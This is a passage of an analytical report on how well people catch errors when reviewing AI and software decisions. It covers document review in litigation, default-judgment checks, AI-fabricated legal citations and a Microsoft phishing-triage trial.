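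Both sides now agree that review raised precision and lowered recall, but they disagree about whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Keeling and colleagues calculate that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall with equal weight, rose from about 0.76 to 0.78. Grossman and Cormack had already quoted the 2020 article's own statement that recall is the more important measure to attorneys, regulators and courts. In their reply, Keeling and colleagues predict that precision will matter more in future.

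They also stress the scale of Project A, where reviewers removed hundreds of thousands of irrelevant and potentially sensitive documents. If the sample's ratio held, reviewers also removed about 35,000 relevant documents for every 100,000 irrelevant ones.

Keeling and colleagues also argue that the loss of recall hardly mattered, because the complete production's recall reached an estimated 92.7%. They attribute the rise largely to family members of selected documents, which the party had to produce even if they scored below the cut-off. But a production that reviewers hadn't filtered could have included family members too, so the 92.7% doesn't show what the reviewers contributed. The figure may also be too high, because the calculation subtracts the relevant documents estimated to remain in the unselected part of the collection, but apparently not those that reviewers rejected. The sample's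 false-override rate suggests that reviewers rejected more than 100,000 relevant documents, although some may have been produced as family members.

Grossman and Cormack criticize the article for drawing a general conclusion from one collection without statistical tests or confidence intervals. Within that collection, the difference between 161 correct removals and 57 wrong ones is far too large to be due to chance, but other reviewers might not do as well on other documents. Grossman and Cormack say their 2017 study also found that human screening of the software's selections raised precision but lowered recall.

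Both sides had professional interests in the answer. Keeling was a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin and led its e-discovery team. One co-author headed e-discovery at AT&T, and the other two advised law firms and companies for Ankura Consulting. Grossman runs an e-discovery law and consulting firm. She and Cormack invented Continuous Active Learning, whose name is a registered trademark.

### The 2026 Redgrave case study

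Keeling is now a managing partner of another law firm, Redgrave LLP. In June 2026, he and three colleagues published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, which compared a generative AI product with a conventional review team. They used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry, most of them unrelated to the question they chose. A document that merely discussed opioid sales did not count as relevant; it had to contain evidence about compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard of federal requirements on drug marketing and controlled substances.

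In one workflow, a lawyer wrote prompts for aiR for Review, made by the software company Relativity, and aiR labelled every document. In the other, Relativity's active-learning software queued documents for a team of 24 people. Cimplifi, which ran this team, reports in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers didn't know they were part of a study. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's output, and judged 73 relevant.

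Keeling's *Results Are In* reports that the AI workflow reached 88% recall (95% confidence interval 78% to 94%) and the conventional review reached 64% (52% to 75%), so the intervals do not overlap. The AI workflow had lower precision, at 29% against 39%, but it took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, while the conventional review took 1,123 hours.

#### Filtered against unfiltered

Cormack and Grossman obtained the data from Redgrave and showed that the recall figures came from different tasks. The 88% for aiR was based on its selections alone, while the 64% for active learning excluded documents that first-pass reviewers had rejected. Cormack and Grossman therefore calculated recall for both products with and without the reviewers' rejections. With them, recall was 59.5% for aiR and 64% for active learning. Without them, it was 88% for aiR and 97.2% for active learning.

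The filter removed about a third of the relevant documents each product had found. The reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, so even perfect software could not have exceeded about 66% recall after filtering. The 4.5-point difference between the two filtered results is too small to show that either product was better.

In Cormack and Grossman's unfiltered comparison, the active-learning software reached 97.2% only because its "selection" was everything it had queued for the reviewers, 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that an unfiltered review on those terms would probably cost too much to be proportionate. The published percentages imply roughly the following counts in the expert's sample of 1,000.

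| Process | Relevant documents missed | Irrelevant documents selected | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| aiR, unfiltered | 9 | 160 | 29% |
| Active learning, filtered | 26 | 73 | 39% |
| Active learning, unfiltered | 2 | about 690 | about 9% |

The reviewers' version of active learning made fewer total errors than aiR alone, 99 against 169, but it missed almost three times as many relevant documents. A party that switched from the reviewers' version to aiR alone would hand over about five extra irrelevant documents for each extra relevant one.

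The comparison closest to this report's question is between the same software with and without reviewers. In the expert's sample, the reviewers accepted about 124 documents, 76 of which the expert considered irrelevant. Applying their decisions to aiR's selection must therefore have removed at least 84 of its 160 irrelevant documents and at most 25 relevant ones. Review reduced total errors, as it had in Project A, but sharply lowered recall.

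But the reviewers never saw aiR's labels. Cormack and Grossman created the filtered result by keeping only the documents that aiR selected and the reviewers had accepted in the other workflow. Reviewers who saw aiR's reasoning might have kept more relevant documents, or more irrelevant ones.

#### Why these reviewers rejected so much more

First-pass reviewers removed fewer than 5% of the relevant documents in Project A and about a third in the Redgrave case. The tasks were very different. About 78% of the documents selected in Project A were relevant, compared with 7% of the whole Redgrave collection, and the Redgrave test of relevance required harder legal judgments. The Redgrave reviewers also had at most about two minutes per document in their 1,123 hours. The studies can't separate these causes, but the gap is large enough that a false-override rate from one matter is a poor guide to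 the next.

The team's own quality check missed the problem. According to passages of the Redgrave paper that ACEDS quotes, the active-learning tool reported 100% recall because a sample of the documents it had discarded contained no relevant ones. That was accurate for the discarded documents, but most of the missed relevant documents were ones that people had read and wrongly rejected. The software had then used those mistaken labels as training data.

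#### Interests and limits

Relativity sells both products in the study. Its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* calls the study independent and uses it to advertise a 98% reduction in review hours. Cimplifi calls itself a neutral participant but also sells AI-enabled review. Cormack and Grossman tested two of their own methods on the same data and found them at least as good as Relativity's products. One of these, trained on 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' decisions and run on an ordinary computer, roughly matched aiR's results. Redgrave made the data available to them, but its prompts remain confidential, and Relativity would not give them enough pricing detail to compare costs.

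The case involved one legal matter, one review team and one attempt at writing prompts. The 45,004 documents were not a random sample of the full collection of 1.4 million, in which relevant documents might be rarer or easier to recognise. Cormack and Grossman add that the results may not carry over to an obscure commercial dispute because the opioid litigation received so much publicity. They don't explain why publicity would matter, but a language model may have learned about the opioid cases during training.

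They also dispute Redgrave's suggestion that precision was low because so few documents were relevant. On the TREC topics, only 0.3% to 1.5% of documents were relevant, yet the best teams reached precision of 67% to 88%. This evidence is weaker if Keeling is right that people on those teams had already removed many of the software's wrong selections.

### Caught errors and disagreements

All these catch rates and false-override rates treat an expert's labels as correct. In the Redgrave case, the first-pass reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those the reviewers accepted. Researchers often summarise such differences as "overlap", the number of documents both people label relevant divided by the number at least one of them labels relevant. The overlap here was about 48 out of 149, or 0.32.

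It is fairly normal for professional reviewers to disagree about which documents are relevant. Cormack and Grossman list earlier comparisons between reviewers in which overlap, the share of documents marked relevant by either reviewer that both marked, ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. When a state archivist judged the same documents at different times, the overlap was between 0.60 and 0.81. At an overlap of 0.60, someone who marks the same number of documents relevant both times would have a recall of only 75% when scored against their own earlier labels, about what lawyers expect of the software.

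The Redgrave expert also changed some of his labels after the blind test. The researchers showed him 151 documents that he had labelled irrelevant and aiR had labelled relevant, together with aiR's reasoning and citations, and he changed ten to relevant. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron adds that the expert moved six more to "borderline", and calculates that the expert's first labels had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Counting those ten as relevant would raise aiR's precision from 29% to about 33%.

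Keeling presents the ten changes as a benefit of using AI alongside an expert, and notes that the expert stood by most of his decisions. Cameron replies that nobody checked whether the expert had been corrected or merely persuaded. There was no second expert, and the researchers didn't ask the first to reconsider any document that he had labelled relevant and aiR had not. The test could therefore only move his labels towards aiR's, and only on documents that aiR had labelled relevant.

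Some changes plainly correct an error. If a reviewer labels an email irrelevant because they overlooked an attachment, and changes the label as soon as someone points it out, the first label was a mistake. Other cases are less clear. If a sales manager's email asks whether a large pharmacy order "looks all right", one lawyer may read it as evidence of a compliance check and another as routine business. When both have read the whole email and the protocol doesn't settle the matter, an "error" is only a label that differs from the expert's.

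The expert's reading can still be the right standard. A party may want its documents sorted as its lead lawyer would sort them, and then a reviewer who applies a different reading, however reasonable, has failed at the task. But the score partly measures how well the lead lawyer explained the request. Cormack and Grossman make this point about the Redgrave case, where the first-pass reviewers, the prompt writer and the expert each had their own idea of relevance. If the expert has guided the reviewers but not the software, an experiment could make human review look better because the reviewers share the expert's interpretation.

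Software trained on reviewers' decisions can nevertheless agree with the expert more than the reviewers do. Cormack and Grossman's method learned only from the first-pass reviewers' decisions, but its overlap with the expert was 0.36, compared with the reviewers' 0.32. One likely explanation is that training captures what the decisions have in common and leaves out some of the reviewers' scattered mistakes. aiR's overlap with the expert was 0.42, higher than the reviewers', when only its "responsive" and "highly responsive" categories counted. It fell to 0.28, below the reviewers', with the broader selection that gave the best AI recall, 88%.

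The finding that review reduced errors in Project A is fairly secure, despite doubts about the experts' labels. The change in total errors depends only on the 218 documents that reviewers removed, 161 of them correctly according to the experts. Review would have failed to reduce errors only if the experts were wrong about at least 52 of those 161, even if they were right about the other 57. That is almost a third of the 161, compared with the 7% of labels that the Redgrave expert changed to relevant on a second look. The size of the reduction is less certain, because moving 20 documents from correct removals to wrong ones would cut it from 104 errors to 64.

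## People checking AI-assisted legal work

The Redgrave reviewers never saw the AI's labels, so we can't tell from their decisions how well people correct a machine. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested this directly in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026). They scored law students working alone, an AI assistant working alone and students using the assistant, all on the same legal requirements. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, but the difference might be due to chance.

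### Reviewing default judgments

If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, which lets it collect without a trial. Many of these creditors are debt buyers, companies that bought the debt from the original lender. In California, debt buyers must meet about a dozen requirements before they can get a default judgment. For example, they must have sued within four years of the last payment, and they must document who has owned the debt since the lender wrote it off. Defendants respond in fewer than 9% of the state's debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people checking whether these requirements are met.

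The assistant used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. For each requirement, it retrieved the relevant pages, extracted quotations and tables, and discarded any that did not match the original filing. It then recommended marking the requirement as satisfied or not satisfied, with an explanation that cited the remaining passages.

Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the AI assistant in a four-hour session that began with 80 minutes of training. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and judged seven requirements in each. The reference standard was the majority view of three research assistants, also law students, who had labelled the cases independently.

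Students with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate on average than those without it and took 25.9% less time per requirement. The table also shows the assistant's accuracy on its own.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
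| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Chain of ownership | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% |

Students using the assistant did better than the assistant alone on four requirements, tied with it on two and did worse on one. The margins were one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues report no significance test for them.

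Each percentage covers 217 decisions, and the published ratios are precise enough to estimate the totals. Out of 1,519 decisions, students alone got about 178 wrong, the assistant alone got 114 wrong, and students with the assistant got 103 wrong. Students therefore made about 75 fewer errors with the assistant than without it. The court would have had 64 fewer errors if it had adopted every recommendation without review. Student review removed another 11, which lowered the error rate from 7.5% to 6.8%.

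The totals give only the net effect, not the catch rate or the false-override rate. The totals for each requirement show that the students corrected at least 16 of the assistant's errors and made at least five of its correct recommendations wrong, but they may have changed many more. A net gain of 11 could easily arise by chance if it came from 40 corrections and 29 false overrides, but chance would be a less likely explanation if it came from 16 corrections and five false overrides.

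#### Missed defects and wrong rejections

Most of the improvement over unaided work came from rejecting fewer valid filings. Wrong rejections fell from about 154 to 85, while the number of defects missed, out of 105, fell from 24 to 18.

The effect on recall varied between requirements. When students checked whether the creditor had requested more than its complaint allowed, recall rose from 0.58 to 0.95, so they missed one of 19 defects instead of eight. But they also wrongly rejected about 20 valid requests instead of 14, which is why their accuracy barely changed. When they checked the debtor's address, recall fell from 0.75 to 0.67, but they missed only two more defects out of 24, and wrong rejections fell from about 25 to 11.

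Whether the address result is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. After a wrong rejection, the creditor usually has to correct or refile its papers. A missed defect can lead a court to take part of someone's wages for a debt the creditor hasn't properly proved. Worledge and colleagues publish recall only for the two groups of students, so their results don't show whether people found more defects than the assistant would have alone.

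The time savings fit the argument that review works best when checking an answer is quicker than producing one. Students saved 30% to 33% of their time on the four requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. They saved only 7% when looking for evidence that the debtor had agreed to the debt, where they already knew which document to open.

The researchers tested their own software on people new to the task. Experienced court staff might catch more of its errors, or might come to trust it too much after months of use. The researchers plan to examine this in a year-long study at the court. GPT-4.1 is also about eighteen months old, and a newer model would probably make fewer errors for reviewers to correct.

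#### The court's own decisions

Worledge and colleagues also audited 100 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 37, the court should have required the creditor to amend its papers first. In four others, the judgment should have been for a smaller amount, and four had defects that should have barred judgment. In a separate sample of 100 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had defects that should have barred judgment.

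No AI was involved in those decisions, so the audit can't show whether human review improves AI output. But it shows why the researchers needed a reference standard other than the court's own rulings.

Time probably explains part of the difference between the court and the students. Even without the assistant, students rejected 79% of cases with the most serious defects. They had a checklist and ten minutes per case, whereas court staff may have as little as four minutes. The research assistants who prepared the labels took 14 minutes on average. A court that gave its staff four minutes to check the assistant's recommendations could not assume they would do as well as the students.

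### Invoice review without a reviewed arm

Companies that hire law firms check the firms' invoices against billing guidelines, which might forbid charging for clerical work or lumping unrelated tasks into one entry. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI models with a group of lawyers and billing specialists on 50 invoices. The two best models correctly decided whether to approve or dispute an invoice 92% of the time, and the weakest model did so 82% of the time. Experienced lawyers, the best human group, were correct 72% of the time.

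The study compares people with models, but nobody reviewed the models' decisions. Whitehouse and colleagues leave combinations of people and models to future research. Although the lawyers were less accurate overall, they could still have improved the best model's results by overruling it only where they had knowledge it lacked.

One of the study's findings suggests that such knowledge exists. The reviewers judged whether each invoice broke the guidelines and whether they would dispute it in practice, given considerations such as the client relationship. Their practical decisions agreed with the reference standard 78% of the time on average, compared with 72% for their strict reading of the guidelines. They lacked the background they would normally have had on each legal matter.

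All five authors worked for Onit, which sells software for managing legal spending, and they urge companies to adopt AI for this task. The 92% figure is 46 correct decisions on only 50 invoices, some of them synthetic, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, were from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current models would do.

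### Errors that survive in students' drafts

Default judgments and invoices call for yes-or-no decisions, but when AI helps to write a memo or letter, invented cases and facts can appear anywhere in the text. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed realistic assignments with Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, designed to work through a problem before answering. The trial used 2024 versions of both tools.

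According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which describes the working paper, 127 students completed six assignments. Their finished work contained three hallucinations (invented cases or facts) when they used Vincent AI and 11 when they used o1-preview. If every student finished all six assignments and the researchers divided the work evenly among the conditions, each count covers about 250 submissions.

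Students without AI also made mistakes of this kind, about as many as the Vincent AI users did, according to the abstract of the working paper, also called *AI-Powered Lawyering*. vLex, which owned Vincent at the time, made the stronger claim in *Ready for Primetime* that the tool "hallucinates even less than human researchers". But the trial counted errors in work that students had finished with the tool's help, not errors in the tool's own answers. Neither vLex nor OpenAI funded the trial, although both gave the participants free access.

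The counts therefore don't measure how many hallucinations the students caught. The students may have deleted dozens or none before handing in their work. The trial also can't show whether they improved on what the tools would have produced alone, because it didn't test the tools without students.

The trial's quality scores don't provide the missing evidence either. Both tools raised overall quality on four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Much of the improvement came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. The clearest gain in accuracy was on an assignment where students used o1-preview to analyse a single document. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), which reported an earlier trial of GPT-4, found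 large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

#### When AI revises human work

Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota, including Schwarcz, studied the opposite arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). About 100 law students wrote a memo without AI, then had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weaker drafts often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. A consultant who commented on an earlier draft of the paper writes in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* that the paper describes the result in many cases as "a modest deterioration".

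Here the AI was revising the students' memos, so the result doesn't measure how well people correct an AI's first draft. But the students still decided what to submit, and some apparently accepted revisions that made a good memo worse. On the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* podcast, Schwarcz suggested that the AI had subtly made their wording less precise. The students were short of time near the end of a three-hour session, so they may not have noticed. He called this explanation speculation.

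Part of the pattern could also be regression to the mean. A memo may receive an unusually high grade partly because its author had a good hour or the grader was generous, and its next grade will then tend to be lower, with or without AI. Likewise, unusually low grades tend to rise. A group that revised without AI would have shown how large this effect was, but every student used AI at that stage.

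Bednar and his colleagues designed the trial mainly to find out whether using AI early on would weaken students' understanding. Half of the students used Gemini to summarise five legal sources, with instructions to check its summary against the originals, and the rest wrote a summary unaided. The AI group produced better summaries and then wrote better memos when neither group could use AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction. One reader argued on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports that the unaided students had too little time to read properly. Schwarcz replied that they used about 69 of the 75 minutes allowed, and that the team had tested the limit beforehand. He added that the trial did not compare AI-assisted review with cursory human review. The trial also did not compare students who checked Gemini's summary with students who didn't.

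### Fabricated citations in court filings

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent US law firm, told a New York bankruptcy court that one of its emergency motions contained AI hallucinations. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that partner Andrew Dietderich sent the judge a letter listing the mistakes, which included fabricated citations and misquoted authorities. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026), he admitted that the firm had not properly reviewed the citations or followed its own protocols.

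Sullivan & Cromwell had rules and training on AI use and a standard review process before filing, but none of these stopped it from filing a motion that contained hallucinated material. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented the other side, found the errors, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors of this kind. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database and found that it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. It counted 885 US cases involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Cases involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 10 October.

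These cases show that fabricated citations get past lawyers, but they don't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers remove before filing. Suppose each of the 587 entries represents one filing and courts noticed every fabrication that reached them. The database would contain the same 587 entries whether lawyers had cleaned up 99% of 58,700 drafts containing AI-fabricated citations or 10% of 652. Courts surely miss some fabrications, so the number that got past lawyers is higher than the database shows.

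Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, the tools may have improved, or courts may have stopped writing decisions about every incident.

#### Failed checks and missing checks

In some of the cases, nobody reviewed the filed version. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 for a brief containing seven quotations that were fabricated or misrepresented. A law clerk had already caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it or having anyone else check it.

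Judges' chambers can make the same kind of mistake. In October 2026, a federal appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case after he issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislative text. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports the judge's explanation that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have gone on the court's docket. If nobody reviewed that draft, the error is not evidence of how well a reviewer would have done, and it should be counted as an error of full automation even though the court never intended to automate the work.

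### Checking that a case exists and that it supports the claim

Anyone can check whether a cited case exists by looking it up, and software can too, such as the automated reference checker Charlotin has developed. Checking whether the case supports the claim takes longer and requires legal judgement. For example, a brief might cite a real decision, with the correct name, date and page number, for the rule that an employer must give written notice before dismissing someone, when the court had only mentioned that the employer in that case did so.

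A reviewer who checks only that the cited cases exist will miss a large share of the errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis by LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, of 3,609 documented errors. Fabricated citations made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Checking perfectly that each case exists would catch only the fabricated citations. Searching the cited decisions for the quoted words would raise the share caught to about 73%, but a reviewer would have to read the decisions to find the rest. The true share that requires reading is probably higher, because courts notice a missing case more easily than a misdescribed one.

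*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and co-authors, 2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve real legal sources before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it, even if the cases it cited were real. No lawyers corrected the answers, so these are error rates for the 2024 versions of the software before human review.

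Some rules focus on whether citations are real and accurate, which is easier to check than whether they support the argument. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a recent court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could satisfy the literal wording with a real, correctly cited case that does nothing for the argument, although other professional duties would still forbid misrepresenting the case.

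After finding a fabricated case, a lawyer also has to find a real source to know whether the statement of law it was cited for is true. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, a party deleted the fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law they were cited for. The court held in December 2025 that this was not a correction and called it a cover-up, according to Vaquill AI.

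Reading a source to check that it supports a claim takes far longer than confirming that it exists. Suppose a brief cites 40 cases, and each takes one minute to look up and ten to read. Confirming that they all exist would take 40 minutes, and checking that they all support the brief's claims would take nearly seven hours. A lawyer with two hours could look up all 40 cases and read eight of them, preferably the eight the argument depends on.

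In the default-judgment experiment, the software discarded quotations that did not match the filings, so the students could concentrate on whether the quoted passages met the legal requirement and whether the assistant had overlooked anything. They still got 103 of 1,519 decisions wrong.

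## Analysts checking automated security decisions

Unlike a lawyer, who can read the whole draft being checked, a security analyst may see only the alerts that software hasn't already closed, so an attack misclassified as harmless can go unnoticed. The closest thing to a direct test of review is a Microsoft trial on phishing emails. Its results imply that having analysts check every verdict would have roughly doubled total errors and left missed attacks almost unchanged.

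### From alert to investigation

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Detection software compares network traffic and system logs with known attack patterns and raises an alert when something matches. A junior (tier-1) analyst either dismisses each alert or escalates it to a senior colleague, who investigates further and decides how to respond. In some centres, an AI agent now does part of the junior analyst's work.

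Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026), in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe a typical case at a university. An alert reported that a device on the network had contacted a domain linked to malware. To assess it, someone had to use a different system for each of four steps: looking up the domain's reputation, searching the logs for the device's internal address, matching the address to a machine and finding its owner.

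Most security alerts turn out to be harmless, and there are too many for analysts to investigate them all. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that large companies face more than 3,000 a day and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. Without an automated system to assess them, those alerts would not be assessed.

If a junior analyst escalates a harmless alert, a senior colleague investigates and finds the mistake. But if the analyst dismisses a real attack, the alert may get no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. The organisation may learn of the error only when the intruder triggers another alert or does visible damage. A team can therefore measure how many of its escalations were justified, but it usually doesn't know what share of attacks it dismissed.

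Software that learns from analysts' decisions inherits this blind spot. Microsoft's GUIDE dataset, which Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues (2024) released with *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, contains a million incidents labelled by customers' analysts. If an analyst dismissed a real attack, the dataset records it as harmless, and software that makes the same mistake is marked correct. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that imitates analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts automatically. It says the reported rates of missed attacks for such systems are low, but a rate measured against analysts' past decisions would leave out every attack the analysts missed.

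### Microsoft's trial on phishing emails

Microsoft sells an AI agent that examines suspicious emails reported by employees. If the agent classifies an email as harmless, it closes the report without showing it to an analyst. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the agent for Microsoft with 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI, another saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and a third saw the emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved.

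The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would respond. In each queue, one malicious email was labeled "not malicious", one harmless email was labeled "malicious", and the other 23 had correct verdicts. This gave the agent 80% recall and 80% precision, close to what Microsoft had measured on larger samples.

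Bono compares analysts who had the agent's help with analysts who didn't, but his results also allow a comparison with the agent alone. They imply the following average errors per queue of five malicious and 20 harmless emails.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analysts alone | 0.9 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Agent alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Analysts review only "malicious" verdicts | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
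| Analysts review every verdict | 0.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

Analysts made half as many errors with the agent's help as without it, but those who reviewed every verdict still made twice as many errors as the agent alone. They corrected half of the planted errors but also changed about 14% of the correct verdicts. At those rates, review reduces total errors only if the agent's error rate is above about 21%, and it was 8%.

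The added errors were nearly all false alarms. Missed attacks barely changed, because the analysts recovered about as many attacks as they wrongly cleared. Analysts who saw a planted "not malicious" verdict on malicious emails missed 46% of them, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict on the same emails.

#### Which verdicts to review

Under Microsoft's arrangement, analysts see only the emails that the agent judged malicious. For every two queues in the trial, analysts removed about one false alarm but also cleared about one real attack, so recall (the share of attacks caught) fell from 80% to 70%. A team that considers a missed attack worse than a false alarm would do better without this review.

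Analysts who reviewed the agent's "not malicious" verdicts caught about half a missed attack per queue and added 2.7 false alarms, or about five for every attack caught. They rejected 54% of the false "not malicious" verdicts, though Bono sees little benefit in showing them these emails because they usually agree with the agent. The trial awarded four points for identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so by that measure the review wasn't quite worthwhile. It would be worthwhile for a team that would rather investigate ten harmless emails than miss one attack.

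*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) finds the same loss of recall in a mathematical model where analysts review only alerts. The model assumes that the detection system flags 98.4% of attacks and that analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review. Reviewing all alerts instead of 12% lowers the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also lowers the detection rate from 97.1% to 88.5%. This loss follows from the assumptions, since 90% of 98.4% is about 88.5%.

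#### How far the trial carries

The agent had a perfect score on the 93 original emails, but only 11 of them were malicious, so its true recall could be as low as about 72%. Analysts who reviewed the "malicious" verdicts on those emails reduced recall from 100% to 88%, but they could not have raised it because the agent had missed no malicious emails.

False overrides may also be more common than in normal work. The participants didn't work for the company that received the emails, so they didn't know its suppliers or staff. Bono paid them partly for speed. He created the planted errors by attaching plausible explanations to wrong verdicts, and the agent's real mistakes might be easier or harder to spot.

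Microsoft has an interest in the results, and Bono emphasises the gains in speed, which favour its product. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, and about 83% of that gain came from not having to read the emails the agent had closed. Microsoft's interest is not a reason to doubt the comparison with the agent alone, which is less flattering and comes from the same data.

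An analyst's willingness to overrule software can also change during a session. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people triage simulated alerts with AI recommendations, some of them deliberately misleading. Some participants accepted the recommendations increasingly readily. Others encountered an error early and kept overriding the AI even after it had improved. Not all the participants were professional analysts, but the result suggests that the share of AI errors an analyst catches in the first hour may not hold for the rest of the shift.

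### Studies inside security centres

Intrusion studies with real analysts mostly measure how they work and how long they take. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, asked five junior analysts at a commercial security operations centre to think aloud while they investigated alerts. Real attacks were too rare for the experiment, so the researchers replayed ten into the centre's data. The analysts carried out 400 investigations, two for each of 200 alerts.

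Analysts looked at the behaviour of the affected computer in 97% of investigations, but at related alerts in only 48% and at evidence about the supposed attack in 58%. In 24 investigations, they cited a "404" (page not found) code as a direct reason for dismissing the alert. Such shortcuts are often sensible, because a connection to a page that doesn't exist can't deliver malware, but they also mean that software trained on analysts' decisions may be learning from brief investigations.

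Kersten and colleagues then gave four other analysts a tool that listed the recommended steps and fetched some of the information. These analysts looked at related alerts in 89% of their 36 investigations and needed fewer actions to investigate real attacks. The tool gave no verdict, so the analysts had no machine decision to review. The study measured what analysts looked at and how many actions they took, not how often they were right.

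The researchers' earlier work, which did measure correctness, found that analysts who followed the recommended steps had 167% higher odds of classifying an alert correctly. If they had been right 60% of the time before, that would raise their accuracy to 80%. A checklist might therefore improve human review without changing the machine.

#### An AI companion on real tickets

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built an AI assistant that gathers the evidence on an alert and drafts a report with a verdict. In their first trial, two of them handled eight real tickets, once with the assistant and once without. They report that the assistant cut the time by about 40%, and the times they list show a cut of 36%.

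The assistant's apparent saving depended heavily on which method they used first. It was 56% on the four tickets they handled manually first, but only 4% on the four they handled with the assistant first, because they already knew those cases when they repeated them manually. Counting only the first attempt at each ticket gives a saving of 37%, but that compares four tickets with four different ones. The researchers did not score whether the verdicts were correct, and they acknowledge the bias of testing their own tool.

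In one reported case, an analyst corrected the assistant by asking for evidence it had not examined. An alert warned of an attempted database attack using a command called REVERSE, and the assistant judged it malicious. When the analyst told it to check the actual traffic, the assistant found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename and changed its verdict.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) then followed six experienced analysts who used a later version of the assistant on 108 tickets they chose. The assistant called 38 tickets benign, 40 uncertain and 30 malicious, and the analysts kept its verdict on 72. They closed 26 of the uncertain tickets as benign. Fifteen of those concerned a service for making one's own computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often did this, but the assistant had no way to look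 it up.

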